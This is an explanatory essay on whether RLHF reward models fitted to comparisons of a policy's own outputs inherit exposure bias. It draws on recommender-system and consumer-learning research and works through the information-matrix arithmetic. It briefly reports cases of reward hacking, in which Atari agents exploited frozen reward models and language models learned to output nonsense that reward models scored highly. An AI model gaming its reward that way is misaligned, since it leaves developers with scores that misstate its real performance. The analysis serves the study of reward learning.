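# Do reward models trained on the policy's own outputs inherit exposure bias?

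## Reward models, comparisons and exposure bias

A reward model scores a language model's responses. It learns from human judgements about which of several responses is best, and sometimes from another AI system's judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judged responses often come from the language model being trained, so each version of that model affects what the reward model can learn next.

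People who ask a vague question would often like a short clarifying question in reply. Suppose a reward model scores such replies too low because the first batch of judgements contained few good examples. Training on those scores makes the replies rarer. When the developers collect new judgements, they sample responses from the updated language model, and hardly any of these contain a clarifying question. The raters, who judge the responses, now choose between full-length guesses. Even careful, honest choices between these give no direct information about clarifying questions, so the reward model's mistake persists into the next round of training.

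Chance might correct the error, if the language model still occasionally produces a clarifying question and a rater prefers it. The reward model might also generalise from related preferences, such as the raters' dislike of confident wrong guesses. Developers could add responses from an older model, and raters who can write responses as well as choose between them could supply the missing question. The opposite error has a more obvious remedy. If the reward model scores clarifying questions too high, the language model will produce them constantly, and raters will have many opportunities to mark them down.

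### The training loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. The policy is the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers start with a model that has already learned to write from large amounts of web text.

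To collect feedback, practitioners sample two or more responses to the same prompt, called the candidate set, and ask a rater which is better. The rater's verdict is a comparison, and it is on-policy if every response in the set came from the current policy. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely, for data from the current family of models, and that they generally assume such data is best for training. Lambert also points out that the winning response is often not correct in any absolute sense, because the rater only judged it better than the other candidates, and all of them may have been wrong.

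The next step turns comparisons into scores. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the chance of winning a comparison to the gap between two rewards. In the form that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives, with r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of responses A and B to the same prompt:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

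If responses A and B have equal rewards, raters should prefer each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), so raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the reward model scores B higher than A by 1 and a rater picks A, the formula gives that choice a probability of only 27%, so fitting raises A's score relative to B's.

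The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A response outside the candidate set does not appear in the calculation, so any score the reward model gives it comes from generalisation.

Developers then optimise the policy. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Pushed too far, this goes badly: Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models without any restraint learned to output nonsense that the reward model happened to score highly. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for departing from a reference policy, normally the model from which training started. The objective is

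average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, as Lambert explains, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

The penalty determines how far an undervalued style, such as asking clarifying questions, declines. In the objective's exact solution, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference policy asks a clarifying question 20% of the time, and the reward model scores those replies 1 point below all others, which it scores alike. With β at 0.5, the share falls from 20% to about 3.3%. With β at 0.1, it falls to roughly one response in 88,000.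 A modest scoring error can therefore nearly eliminate a style, although real training only approximates this solution and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

Finally, developers can repeat the whole sequence by sampling from the latest policy, collecting comparisons, refitting the reward model and training the policy again. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude were going through many rounds of training by 2026, though their makers have not published the full details.

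### Two meanings of exposure bias

Recommender systems, which suggest items on shopping and streaming sites, have a similar loop, and researchers call one of its effects exposure bias. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, say that it happens when users see only some of the items, "so that unobserved interactions do not always represent negative preference". A missing click can mean that the user dislikes an item or has never come across it. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) gives the examples of a Radiohead fan who has not played certain alternative rock tracks, probably because she does not know them, and of New York diners who encounter only restaurants in New York.

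According to Chen and colleagues, what a user sees depends on the previous recommender's choices, the popularity of the items, the user's own searches, and background factors such as friends and location. The previous recommender matters most for the comparison with RLHF, since its selections shape the behaviour that becomes the next system's training data. The survey cites simulations in which this loop made popular items even more popular and unpopular ones less so.

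Only part of this carries over to reward models. A recommender that learns from clicks often has to treat the absence of a click as weak evidence of dislike, and much of the literature on exposure bias is about correcting for that assumption. A reward model that learns from comparisons does not need the assumption, because a response that no rater saw is not treated as evidence either way. The feedback loop does carry over, and so does exposure bias in a broader sense, meaning error in learned preferences that arises because some options appear far more often than others.

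An option's exposure includes both how often it appears and which alternatives appear beside it. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, distinguish overexposure, where some items appear more often than others, from competition, where an item tends to appear beside unusually strong or weak alternatives. A mediocre response wins many comparisons if the other candidates are poor. The Bradley-Terry model partly corrects for this by giving a response less credit for beating a weak opponent. It is the two-option case of the multinomial logit model, a standard tool for predicting choices among any number of options.

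That protection depends on people choosing as the formula assumes. In a three-item example from Krause and Oosterhuis, the multinomial logit model and a rival model both give the weakest item an 11.9% chance of being chosen over the strongest. When the third item is added, the weakest item's chance falls to 9.0% under the first model and 5.3% under the rival. An analyst who assumed the wrong model would therefore misread the same choices. Krause and Oosterhuis also found, in experiments on synthetic data, that assuming the wrong model made the estimated preferences more vulnerable to exposure bias.

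In research on text generation, "exposure bias" means something else. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a mismatch between training, when a model predicts the next word of a real text, and generation, when it must continue from its own earlier words, which may be mistaken. The remedy is to train the model on its own outputs, an approach that *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) still uses. For reward models, the policy's own outputs are instead the suspected cause of the problem.

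### Slow, block or change

Asking whether reward models inherit exposure bias runs together three questions, and evidence on one of them need not settle the others.

If the sampling distribution slows learning, the error still shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but more comparisons are needed than with a better choice of responses. A comparison bears directly on the value of clarifying questions when only one of the two responses asks one. In the example above, with two independently sampled responses per prompt, that happens in about 3,200 of every 10,000 comparisons while the policy still matches the reference policy. At β = 0.5, the number drops to about 630. Raters can still correct the error, but they need about five times as many comparisons.

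Exposure bias blocks learning when no number of further comparisons from the same distribution would change the estimate. This happens if the policy never asks a clarifying question or always asks one, because raters then can't compare responses with and without one. Strictly speaking, the KL penalty rules out the first case, because the exact solution leaves some probability on everything the reference policy could produce. But at β = 0.1, there is about a four-in-five chance that 10,000 comparisons would include no useful ones, so the model's developers would struggle to tell very slow learning from blocked learning. Both outcomes have counterparts in economics. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) show that consumers learn their own tastes slowly from bundles weighted towards already popular combinations, and stop learning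 when the errors in their estimates cancel out within a bundle.

*Does it change what the reward model learns, even with unlimited data?* Krause and Oosterhuis adopt a similar criterion from earlier work, under which a model resists exposure bias if the distribution of exposure does not affect its rankings in the limit of infinite data. They note that a model can meet this criterion and still rank items wrongly because of some other bias.

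Whether a reward model passes depends on how well it can represent what raters want. A very crude one might be able to learn only "longer is better" or "longer is worse", while raters like extra length up to 300 words and dislike it after that. This model will learn that longer is better if it is fitted to short responses, and that longer is worse if it is fitted to long ones. More comparisons of the same kind will make the result more certain but not more correct. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a gap can remain even with a sufficiently large training set if the data come from the wrong distribution. A reward model flexible enough to capture the change at 300 words would avoid the problem, provided that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that responses of every relevant length keep some chance of appearing together in a comparison, and sampling would then affect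 only how fast it learns.

More comparisons of the same kind will eventually fix slow learning but not blocked learning, which needs different responses. If the sampling distribution changes the answer itself, developers have to change the reward model or the mix of responses they fit it to.

### Early warnings

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written largely at DeepMind, described the danger well before the consumer model appeared. It lists the distribution of feedback among the main obstacles to learning rewards from people. Leike and colleagues want a reward model to be accurate about situations the agent has never visited, partly to keep the agent away from bad ones and partly to encourage it to explore good ones. The neglected clarifying question is one of the good ones.

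The same paper gives a reason to sample from the current model. In early experiments on Atari games, agents learned to exploit reward models that no longer received feedback, so the reward model's score climbed while the true game score collapsed. Fresh feedback on the agent's current behaviour lets people notice and correct such exploits. But Leike and colleagues call such feedback "only reactive", because it concerns outcomes that have already occurred. They suggest also asking people about hypothetical situations, perhaps in words, but say that a principled solution to the underlying problem is unclear.

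Casper and colleagues came closer to the present question five years later. They warn that when developers train the reward model and the policy together, features with overestimated rewards will take up more and more of the feedback data and "features with underestimated rewards will disappear". Errors can then accumulate, and they become hard to correct through feedback once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives. This loss of diversity is realistic, since the survey also cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's responses less diverse. But the warning seems stronger for underestimated features than for overestimated ones, because raters can keep judging a feature that fills the feedback data.

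Casper and colleagues also do not recommend going back to a fixed set of comparisons, because they think the reward model would probably generalise badly. They class the problem as "tractable", meaning that better methods could address it without abandoning RLHF. They base their warning on reasoning about how the loop works, and do not estimate how often an undervalued feature disappears or how many rounds the error lasts.

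## What the consumer-learning model shows, and how far it has been tested

Estimating how long such an error lasts requires a model of how a learner uses the data it gets. Della Lena and colleagues describe one from consumer economics, in which a consumer does not know her own tastes and a provider decides what she gets to try. She learns only from how much she enjoys each experience, so the provider's choices affect which of her mistakes she is likely to notice.

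### Learning tastes from mixed experiences

At each step the provider offers a bundle, which can be several goods consumed together or one product with several attributes. Let x be the list of amounts in the bundle and b the list of the consumer's true tastes, with one number for each good. (Della Lena and colleagues write tastes as β, which in RLHF stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) The consumer's enjoyment, or utility, is

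u = α + x·b + noise

The term x·b multiplies each amount by the matching taste and adds up the results. The consumer knows the baseline α, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². She observes only the total, u, so if she enjoys a meal of bread and cheese, she can't tell directly which of the two was responsible.

To divide the credit, she fits her whole history by ordinary least squares, the standard method for estimating several effects at once. The information matrix, Z, summarizes what she has consumed. If each good is either present or absent, the diagonal of Z counts how often she has had each good, and the other entries count how often she has had each pair together. The inverse of Z, W, measures her remaining uncertainty. The diagonal of σ²W gives the variance of each estimated taste, and the other entries show how the errors in two estimates move together.

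After each new bundle she updates her estimates, b̂, by the rule

new b̂ = old b̂ + surprise × W x / (1 + x·W x)

The surprise is the utility she experienced minus the utility she expected, or u − α − x·b̂. The product W x has one entry per good, which sets that good's share of the surprise even if the good was not in the bundle. The quantity x·W x is the variance of her prediction for this bundle, in units of σ². When she already knows a bundle's value well, this variance is small and she attributes most of any surprise to noise.

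Della Lena and colleagues work through a history with four goods, which might be soup, bread, cheese and wine. The consumer has had each of them alone once. She has also had soup with bread, bread with cheese, and cheese with wine, once each. Her information matrix is therefore:

| | Soup | Bread | Cheese | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
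| Wine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Now she has soup alone again, and her enjoyment is 1 higher than she expected. The update rule changes her estimates by +0.38 for soup, −0.15 for bread, +0.06 for cheese and −0.03 for wine. If soup is better than she thought, it probably contributed more to her enjoyment of the meal it shared with bread, and bread contributed less. But then cheese contributed more to its meal with bread, and wine less to its meal with cheese. Her estimate for wine changes even though she had only soup, because a chain of shared meals links the two. A good with no such link to soup would keep its old estimate.

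### Errors that cancel

A consumer can keep two wrong estimates if their errors cancel out. In one of the paper's simulations, she starts out valuing bread at 0.9 and cheese at 1.2, when both are really worth 1. She expects a plate with two parts bread to one part cheese to give her 2 × 0.9 + 1.2 = 3, and on average it does, so she has no reason to change either estimate.

Della Lena and colleagues call such a bundle orthogonal to the estimation error, because the amounts, each multiplied by its matching error, add up to zero. Their Proposition 3 gives the proportions for any two goods when the consumer overestimates one and underestimates the other. If the error on cheese is twice as large as the error on bread, the plate needs twice as much bread as cheese. If she overestimated both, no such plate would exist, because every combination would disappoint her on average and she would keep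 lowering her estimates.

This result holds on average. On any one occasion the noise still moves her estimates a little, and afterwards the old proportions no longer cancel exactly. To keep both errors in place, a provider would have to know what they were and keep adjusting the plate.

A bundle that does surprise her can make one of the errors worse. Suppose that, in the four-good history, she overestimates soup by 0.1, underestimates bread by 0.2 and is right about the rest. A meal with one unit of each will, on average, please her 0.1 more than she expects. She can't tell which good caused the surprise, so she raises her estimates of both. Her estimate for bread rises by 0.015, as it should. Her estimate for soup, already too high, rises by more, 0.024, because she has had soup less often and is less sure of it.

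According to Proposition 3, this requires a fairly balanced bundle when the errors in the two estimates are negatively correlated, as they are for soup and bread. If the bundle had more than 2.6 units of bread per unit of soup, she would attribute the surprise mainly to the bread and lower her estimate for soup.

### Information in every direction

In the long run, the consumer's estimates converge on her true tastes only if her information keeps growing in every direction. A direction is any weighted combination of tastes, such as the value of bread alone or the difference between bread and cheese. Someone who always eats bread and cheese together in equal amounts will learn the value of the pair very precisely but nothing about which she prefers, however much she eats. This is blocked learning in the strict sense. Under Proposition 4, avoiding it requires the smallest eigenvalue of the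 information matrix to grow without limit. This eigenvalue measures how much she knows about the direction she has explored least, and it stops growing if, for example, the provider drops one good from every bundle.

Proposition 4 also gives the fastest way to learn. Della Lena and colleagues compare bundles whose squared amounts add up to one. With n goods and t bundles, the consumer's total expected squared error cannot fall below σ²n²/t. She reaches that minimum by trying each good alone, equally often. If amounts cannot be negative, no other schedule reaches it.

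The four-good history falls short of this standard. After seven meals containing ten servings in all, the variances of its four estimates add up to 2.19σ². Eight single-serving meals, two for each good, would have reduced the total to 2σ². Because some meals contained more than one serving, she lost some of the information that the extra servings could have provided.

The advantage of single goods depends on utility being a simple sum. If cheese makes bread better, a consumer who never has them together will never find out. In an appendix on such interactions, Della Lena and colleagues show that she needs to try goods both singly and in pairs.

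### Why popular bundles teach least

A provider can use errors to hide one another only if it knows what the errors are. Proposition 5 covers a provider that knows only what the consumer has received before, and in which combinations.

The result rests on the eigenvectors of the information matrix, a set of directions that divide up what the consumer knows without overlap. Each has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how much she knows about it. In the proof of Proposition 5, one more unit-length bundle along such a direction reduces the total variance of her estimates by

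σ² / (λ(λ + 1))

so the more she already knows about a direction, the less another experience of it teaches her.

The popularity-biased bundle lies along the direction with the largest eigenvalue. It gives most weight to goods that the consumer has consumed often and alongside other goods she has consumed often. If she had only ever consumed goods one at a time, it would contain only the good she had consumed most. In the four-good history, it contains about 0.65 units each of bread and cheese and 0.27 each of soup and wine. Its eigenvalue is 4.41, so consuming it once reduces the total variance by only 0.04σ².

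The correlation-breaking bundle lies along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, which is 1 in this history. Compared with a standard meal, it has half a unit more each of bread and wine and half a unit less each of soup and cheese. It separates the goods she has had together and reduces the total variance by 0.5σ², about twelve times as much as the popularity-biased bundle does. This is the largest reduction any unit-length bundle can achieve, and the popularity-biased bundle's is the smallest.

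Della Lena and colleagues give the matrices for this history but not the variances below, which can be calculated directly from them. Each meal has unit length.

| What the consumer has next | Total variance of her four estimates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.19σ² |
| One popularity-biased bundle | 2.15σ² |
| An unlimited number of popularity-biased bundles | 1.96σ² |
| Soup alone, once | 1.91σ² |
| Soup and cheese in equal amounts, once | 1.86σ² |
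| One correlation-breaking bundle | 1.69σ² |

This consumer learns more from one more bowl of soup than from any number of popularity-biased meals. Those meals can remove all her uncertainty about one direction, but it is the one she already knew most about, and her uncertainty about the other three stays the same.

Della Lena and colleagues point out that negative amounts make sense for attributes, since a phone can have a better camera and a smaller battery than some reference model. Where negative amounts make no sense, as with soup, a provider can approximate the ideal bundle by favouring goods with weak links to the rest. Soup with cheese, a pairing this consumer has never had, is one such approximation, and it does better than soup alone.

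The paper also tracks the condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest and measures how unevenly the consumer's knowledge is spread. It starts at 4.41. One popularity-biased bundle raises it to 5.41 and one correlation-breaking bundle lowers it to 2.78. Repeating the popularity-biased bundle increases it without limit.

Repeating the correlation-breaking bundle is also a mistake, because variety across bundles eventually matters more than the merits of any one bundle. After the consumer has had it once, her least explored direction becomes the contrast between soup and wine on one side and bread and cheese on the other, so the provider should vary those next. In a noiseless simulation with two goods, Della Lena and colleagues found that repeating one correlation-breaking bundle brought the estimates closer to the true values, but they reached those values only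 when the two single goods were alternated.

### Lasting errors without a lean

Popularity-biased exposure makes the consumer's chance errors about her tastes last longer, in either direction, but it doesn't make her lean towards popular goods. Her estimates are unbiased, meaning that they equal her true tastes when averaged over the possible noise, whether her meals were varied or monotonous. A consumer who has had little wine is as likely to overrate it as to underrate it.

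The provider chooses what the consumer tries but cannot set her estimates, which she forms herself using a sound statistical method. This makes the result interesting for honest learners, because careful analysis does not make up for data that contain little information about the question.

The guarantee of unbiasedness holds only if the schedule of bundles does not depend on how earlier experiences turned out. Suppose a new dish is worth exactly 0, and each tasting gives either +1 or −1 with equal probability. A diner who gets −1 never orders it again, so her estimate stays at −1. A diner who gets +1 orders it once more, and her two tastings average either 1 or 0. The average estimate across all diners is −0.25, which is below the dish's true value because only diners who liked the first tasting get a second one that can correct their estimate. This calculation is not from the paper, but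 it describes a common situation, in which early impressions determine later exposure.

The model also assumes that the consumer knows the baseline α. If she holds a fixed but wrong belief about it, she keeps attributing the difference between her belief and the true baseline to the goods. Della Lena and colleagues show that her estimates then never converge to the truth, even with information in every direction. If she instead estimates the baseline along with her tastes, the main results still hold, with each bundle measured relative to her average bundle.

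In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, a monopolist who cares a good deal about future sales sometimes benefits from helping a consumer learn her tastes. If the seller knows that a good the consumer undervalues would bring more profit than her present favourite once she appreciated it, the best plan is to help her discover it. A seller that doesn't know her tastes should choose popularity-biased bundles if it expects her to be disappointed on average, and correlation-breaking bundles if it expects her to be pleasantly surprised. A laboratory that trains reward models may not share these commercial motives, but a bundle's effect on learning does not depend on why the provider chose it.

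### Actors as goods

Della Lena and colleagues apply the model to one real dataset of films. They treat each film as a bundle whose goods are its leading actors, and the world's audience as a single consumer. A film's inflation-adjusted box-office earnings stand for the utility that consumer got from it. The sample has 680 films released between 1964 and 2020, and 121 actors who each appeared in at least six films with earnings data.

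The exercise shows how real exposure can leave tastes hard to separate. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint appear in exactly the same films in this sample, so least squares cannot divide the credit for Harry Potter between them, and the analysis must treat such pairs as one. The least explored direction in the data is almost entirely the contrast between William Shatner and Leonard Nimoy, who nearly always appeared together in *Star Trek*. Finding out which of them drew the audience would require more films with only one of them. The data could not separate the contributions of all 121 actors until the 554th of the 680 films, *Puss in Boots* in 2011.

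A new film can also change the estimates for actors who aren't in it. When *Thor: Ragnarok* came out in 2017, the calculation revised the estimate for Cate Blanchett, who is in the film. It also lowered the estimates for Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio and raised the one for Samuel L. Jackson, because chains of shared films connect these three actors to Blanchett.

This is weak evidence about consumers. Della Lena and colleagues describe it as a way to clarify the mechanism, and say they are not trying to support the theory or establish causes. The estimates are those an audience *would* form if it learned by least squares. Nobody measured what audiences believed about these actors, before or after any film. Box-office earnings are also an odd measure of enjoyment, since most people buy a ticket before they know whether they will like the film.

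### Platforms that learn from people's choices

Recommender systems tend to overexpose items that are already prominent, according to a 2024 survey by Klimashevskaia and others. Della Lena and colleagues cite the survey and interpret this popularity bias as a real-world case of their slow-learning bundles, with Netflix's "Top 10" lists and Amazon's "Best Sellers" as examples. Overexposure alone doesn't show that anyone learns more slowly, and much of the theoretical work on popularity bias concerns learning by the platform rather than by consumers.

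*Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) models a platform that estimates the quality of a set of items from users' ratings. Each user sees the platform's scores, adds a private liking for some of the items, and picks the item with the highest total. The user then rates that item. The platform averages the ratings to produce scores for the next user, but it never observes the private likings.

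Averaging the ratings gives the wrong answer in this loop. Users with no strong preference tend to pick the item with the top score, and they rate it on its quality alone. Items with lower scores attract only users who particularly like them, and who therefore rate them highly. As a result, the best item looks worse than it should compared with the others. Schmit and Riquelme prove that if the best two items are close enough in quality, the platform keeps misleading a constant fraction of users forever, however many ratings it collects. The gap can be fairly large. With 100 items, and a 2% chance that a given user has a private liking worth 1 point for a given item, the result holds for any quality gap below 0.86 points.

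More data does not help here, because the ratings measure the wrong thing. Schmit and Riquelme suggest asking users how an item compared with their expectations, which would remove the private liking from the answer. However, they say only an empirical study could show whether people would answer as intended. The platform could also assign items at random, which would solve the problem but is rarely practical for hotels or restaurants.

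The other main result is that the platform does not need to arrange any exploration if the feedback is free of this bias and tastes vary enough. People with unusual tastes will try items with poor scores anyway, and their ratings correct the scores. The platform's regret, meaning the total value that users lose by not choosing their best item, then grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. The proof assumes that some users' private liking for an item is strong enough to outweigh any difference in scores. The guarantee becomes very weak as the number of items grows, though performance in simulations was much better. So a feedback loop doesn't have to make its early mistakes permanent if something outside the loop keeps sending people to neglected items.

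Popularity can also influence the choices themselves. In *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023), a user's chance of selecting an item depends on the sum of its quality, its position in the list and a bonus that grows with the number of earlier selections. The platform sees only which item the user selected. A frequently chosen item might be good, or it might be chosen because it was popular before, and Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that in general a platform cannot distinguish the two from selection data, however much it collects. Platforms that ignore the problem keep losing value for users at a constant rate.

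If the items and users are varied enough, a ranking method can separate quality from popularity. Tennenholtz and colleagues construct one that does so by ranking uncertain items optimistically, and its average loss per user shrinks towards zero. They stress that this kind of exploration is essential, though its purpose is to limit the harm from popularity bias, not to eliminate the bias.

Both papers use theorems and simulations about assumed users to support the general idea that a system can learn badly from data it helped to create, but the errors they describe differ from those in the consumer model. Della Lena and colleagues' consumer gives herself accurate feedback about too few combinations, whereas the platforms in the two papers receive misleading feedback. The platforms would draw the wrong conclusions even if they showed every item equally often in their lists, because users still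 choose which items to rate.

### People who narrow their own exposure

In Della Lena and colleagues' model, the consumer takes whatever the provider offers. Most people have some say in what they consume, and this can narrow their exposure. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulate users who choose items such as films one at a time and learn about similar items from each choice. In their small example, four items sit around a circle, and the user starts with the same expectations about each. She tries one and finds it is worth 0.5 more than she expected. Her expected value rises by 0.25 for each of the two neighbouring items but by only 0.125 for the item opposite, so she picks a neighbour next.

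Risk aversion strengthens the effect, because trying one item also makes the user more certain about its neighbours than about the item opposite. By the paper's formulas, a user with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 would choose a neighbour next even if the first item had been worth 0.5 less than she expected. The item opposite would then have the higher expected value, but she would be too uncertain about it to choose it.

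In the simulations, recommendations reduce this narrowing by giving users information about items they have not tried, which leads them to explore more widely. They also steer different users towards the same items, so users' consumption becomes more alike even as each person's becomes more diverse. Aridor and colleagues built the model to explain a 2014 empirical study by Nguyen and others of how people choose films. In that study, even people who did not follow recommendations watched an increasingly narrow range of films, and recommendations could make what people watched more diverse.

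This weakens any simple account in which a system restricts the exposure of people who would otherwise explore. The system should be compared with what the learner would have tried without it, which may have been narrower still. None of this contradicts the consumer model, whose results depend only on which bundles the consumer has, not on who picked them. Aridor and colleagues find that users with more varied consumption are not always better off, as one would expect if they don't enjoy some of that variety.

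### What people lose by following recommendations

Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, come closest to measuring how much less people know about their own tastes because they use a recommender. They use MovieLens, a public dataset with more than a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. They select 400 people who had each rated over 420 films, and set aside 20 of each person's films for testing.

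They then simulate different ways of choosing which of the remaining films to watch next. A self-exploring user chooses films according to her current beliefs about her tastes, with some randomness where she is unsure. Another user always watches what a personalised recommender suggests, and the recommender bases its suggestions on the ratings of thousands of other people. Either way, the simulated user receives the rating the real person gave the film and updates her estimates of how much she cares about the film's average rating and about 50 tags, such as "great ending" and "good soundtrack".

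Following the recommender leads to better choices. On the 20 test films, these choices are soon better than even those of a simulated user who knows her tastes for all the tags from the start, because other people's ratings contain information about a film that its tags do not. People with moderately unusual tastes gain the most. Average ratings already serve mainstream viewers well, and viewers with very unusual tastes have few similar people whose ratings the recommender can use.

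But the followers learn less about themselves. Their beliefs move away from the starting point more slowly than the self-explorers' beliefs do. This measure alone would not prove much, since beliefs can move a long way in the wrong direction. Rafieian and Zuo therefore also have the followers choose among the 20 films without help, and they choose worse than the self-explorers. The followers' beliefs do continue to change, so their learning is slowed rather than blocked.

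Making the recommender unavailable at random 30% of the time recovers most of the loss. Users then choose about as well on their own as the self-explorers do, and the quality of what they watch stays close to that of users who always follow the recommender. Rafieian and Zuo suggest that platforms, or users themselves, could adopt such a policy.

The recommender in this experiment narrows users' experience through personalisation rather than popularity. A system that learns what someone likes and then supplies it also stops giving her the variety she would need to learn why she likes it. In the consumer model, personalisation and popularity have the same effect on her information, because in both cases she keeps returning to directions she has already explored.

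The finding that a recommender can predict ratings better than the tags do comes from real ratings, but the users' choices and learning are simulated, so the results that depend on them are less certain. Rafieian and Zuo assume that users update their beliefs by a standard statistical rule. A person who learns from films in some other way, or who already knows what she likes, might lose much less. They mention a 2019 model by Dzyabura and Hauser in which consumers learn what matters to them while searching for a product, but not from using it. Rafieian and Zuo propose a long-run randomised field experiment to check their own findings on real people.

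## Carrying the consumer result over to a reward model

Much like this consumer, a reward model receives overall verdicts and has to divide the credit among the traits of the responses, using only the responses that were sampled. Della Lena and colleagues do not discuss reward models, and no published study appears to connect the two, so the derivation below is new. Its numbers are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured.

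### From bundles to differences

Suppose a reward model describes each response by a list of features, φ, and computes the reward as a weighted sum, φ·w. The weights w correspond to the consumer's tastes. Real reward models are neural networks, but their last step usually has this form, and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use it to measure how much a comparison reveals. Let d be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let p be the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first. Each comparison then adds

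p(1 − p) d d′

to the information matrix. The table d d′ has one row and one column per feature, and each entry is the product of two differences. In the consumer model a bundle x adds x x′, so the difference between two responses takes the place of the bundle.

Take three traits: asking a question, using a list and apologising. One response asks a question and uses a list. The other uses a list and apologises, so d is (1, 0, −1). If the rater is equally likely to prefer either response, the comparison adds:

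| | Question | List | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| List | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The rater's choice is evidence about the value of the question relative to the apology, but not about the value of lists. The consumer could not have had this kind of experience with food, because a meal can't contain a negative amount of soup. But one response can easily lack a trait that the other has, so a well-chosen pair can separate two traits much as a bundle that breaks their correlation does.

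The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the choice is a toss-up. It falls to 0.20 when the reward gap is 1 and to 0.007 when the gap is 5. Shen and colleagues liken very uneven comparisons to a chess match between a world champion and a newcomer, where the result is little help in judging how good either player is. Even a toss-up provides only as much information as a direct report of the reward difference with a noise variance of 4.

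### Traits that both responses share

The zeros in the table are the biggest difference from the consumer model. A consumer who has bread with every meal gets more information about bread each time and becomes over-familiar with it. But if a policy uses a list in every response, lists cancel out of every on-policy comparison, so the reward model learns nothing about their value, however many comparisons it is trained on.

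Two independent samples from a policy that shows a trait with probability q differ on that trait with probability 2q(1 − q). A trait that appears in 95% of responses differs in only 9.5% of pairs, the same share as a trait that appears in 5%. For all traits together, the average of d d′ is twice the covariance matrix of the policy's features on that prompt. On-policy comparisons therefore give information only about the ways the policy's responses vary. The closest counterpart is the consumer who must also estimate her baseline and learns from departures from her average bundle.

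Errors about a trait also stay hidden when both responses share it, because they cancel in the comparison. If both responses contain a list and the reward model gives every list 2 points too many, it overrates both by 2 points and predicts the rater's choice as well as it would without the error. This happens without anyone arranging it, whereas the consumer would keep two wrong estimates only if a provider knew her errors and mixed the goods in exactly the right proportions.

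### Differences that shrink

The consumer model's results on the speed of learning assume that every bundle has the same length. Each new bundle therefore adds the same total to the eigenvalues of the information matrix, and the provider chooses only which directions receive it. During policy training, this total shrinks because d gets shorter as the policy's responses converge.

Suppose a typical pair has a reward gap of 1, and that after more training the two responses differ half as much on every feature. The choice is now closer, so p(1 − p) rises from 0.197 to 0.235. But every entry of d d′ falls to a quarter, so the comparison adds only about 30% as much information as before.

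This convergence seems to be common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which responses settled into narrow styles during reward optimisation, even where several answers were valid. A consumer shown popularity-biased bundles at least keeps learning about her usual combination, whereas comparisons between near-identical responses give a reward model almost no information in any direction.

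### An estimate that chooses its own evidence

The provider that slows learning with popularity-biased bundles chooses them based on the consumer's history, without knowing her estimates. In iterated RLHF, the reward model's estimates determine which outputs it is trained on next, because the policy favours outputs the reward model scores highly.

Suppose the reference policy writes two styles, A and B, equally often. Raters like them equally, but the reward model scores A 0.5 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it predicts that raters would choose A 62% of the time, which is 12 percentage points too often. Errors of this size are realistic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares four reward models with human judgements on traits such as vagueness and structure. Even on structure, where the models came closest to people, their preference rates were off by about 15%, though the comparison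 does not show that uneven exposure caused the errors.

As with the clarifying questions, optimisation magnifies the error. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, with two possible outcomes, the exact solution multiplies each one's reference probability by its preference rate raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, the odds of 62 to 38 are raised to the tenth power, and A becomes 148 times as common as B. In the paper's example, a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, but the optimal policy would still use one of them nearly all the time.

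| | Share of B | On-policy pairs containing both styles | Comparisons needed for 64 such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 1 in 2 | 128 |
| β = 0.5 | 27% | 1 in 2.5 | 163 |
| β = 0.2 | 7.6% | 1 in 7 | 456 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.67% | 1 in 75 | 4,800 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.0045% | 1 in 11,000 | 705,000 |

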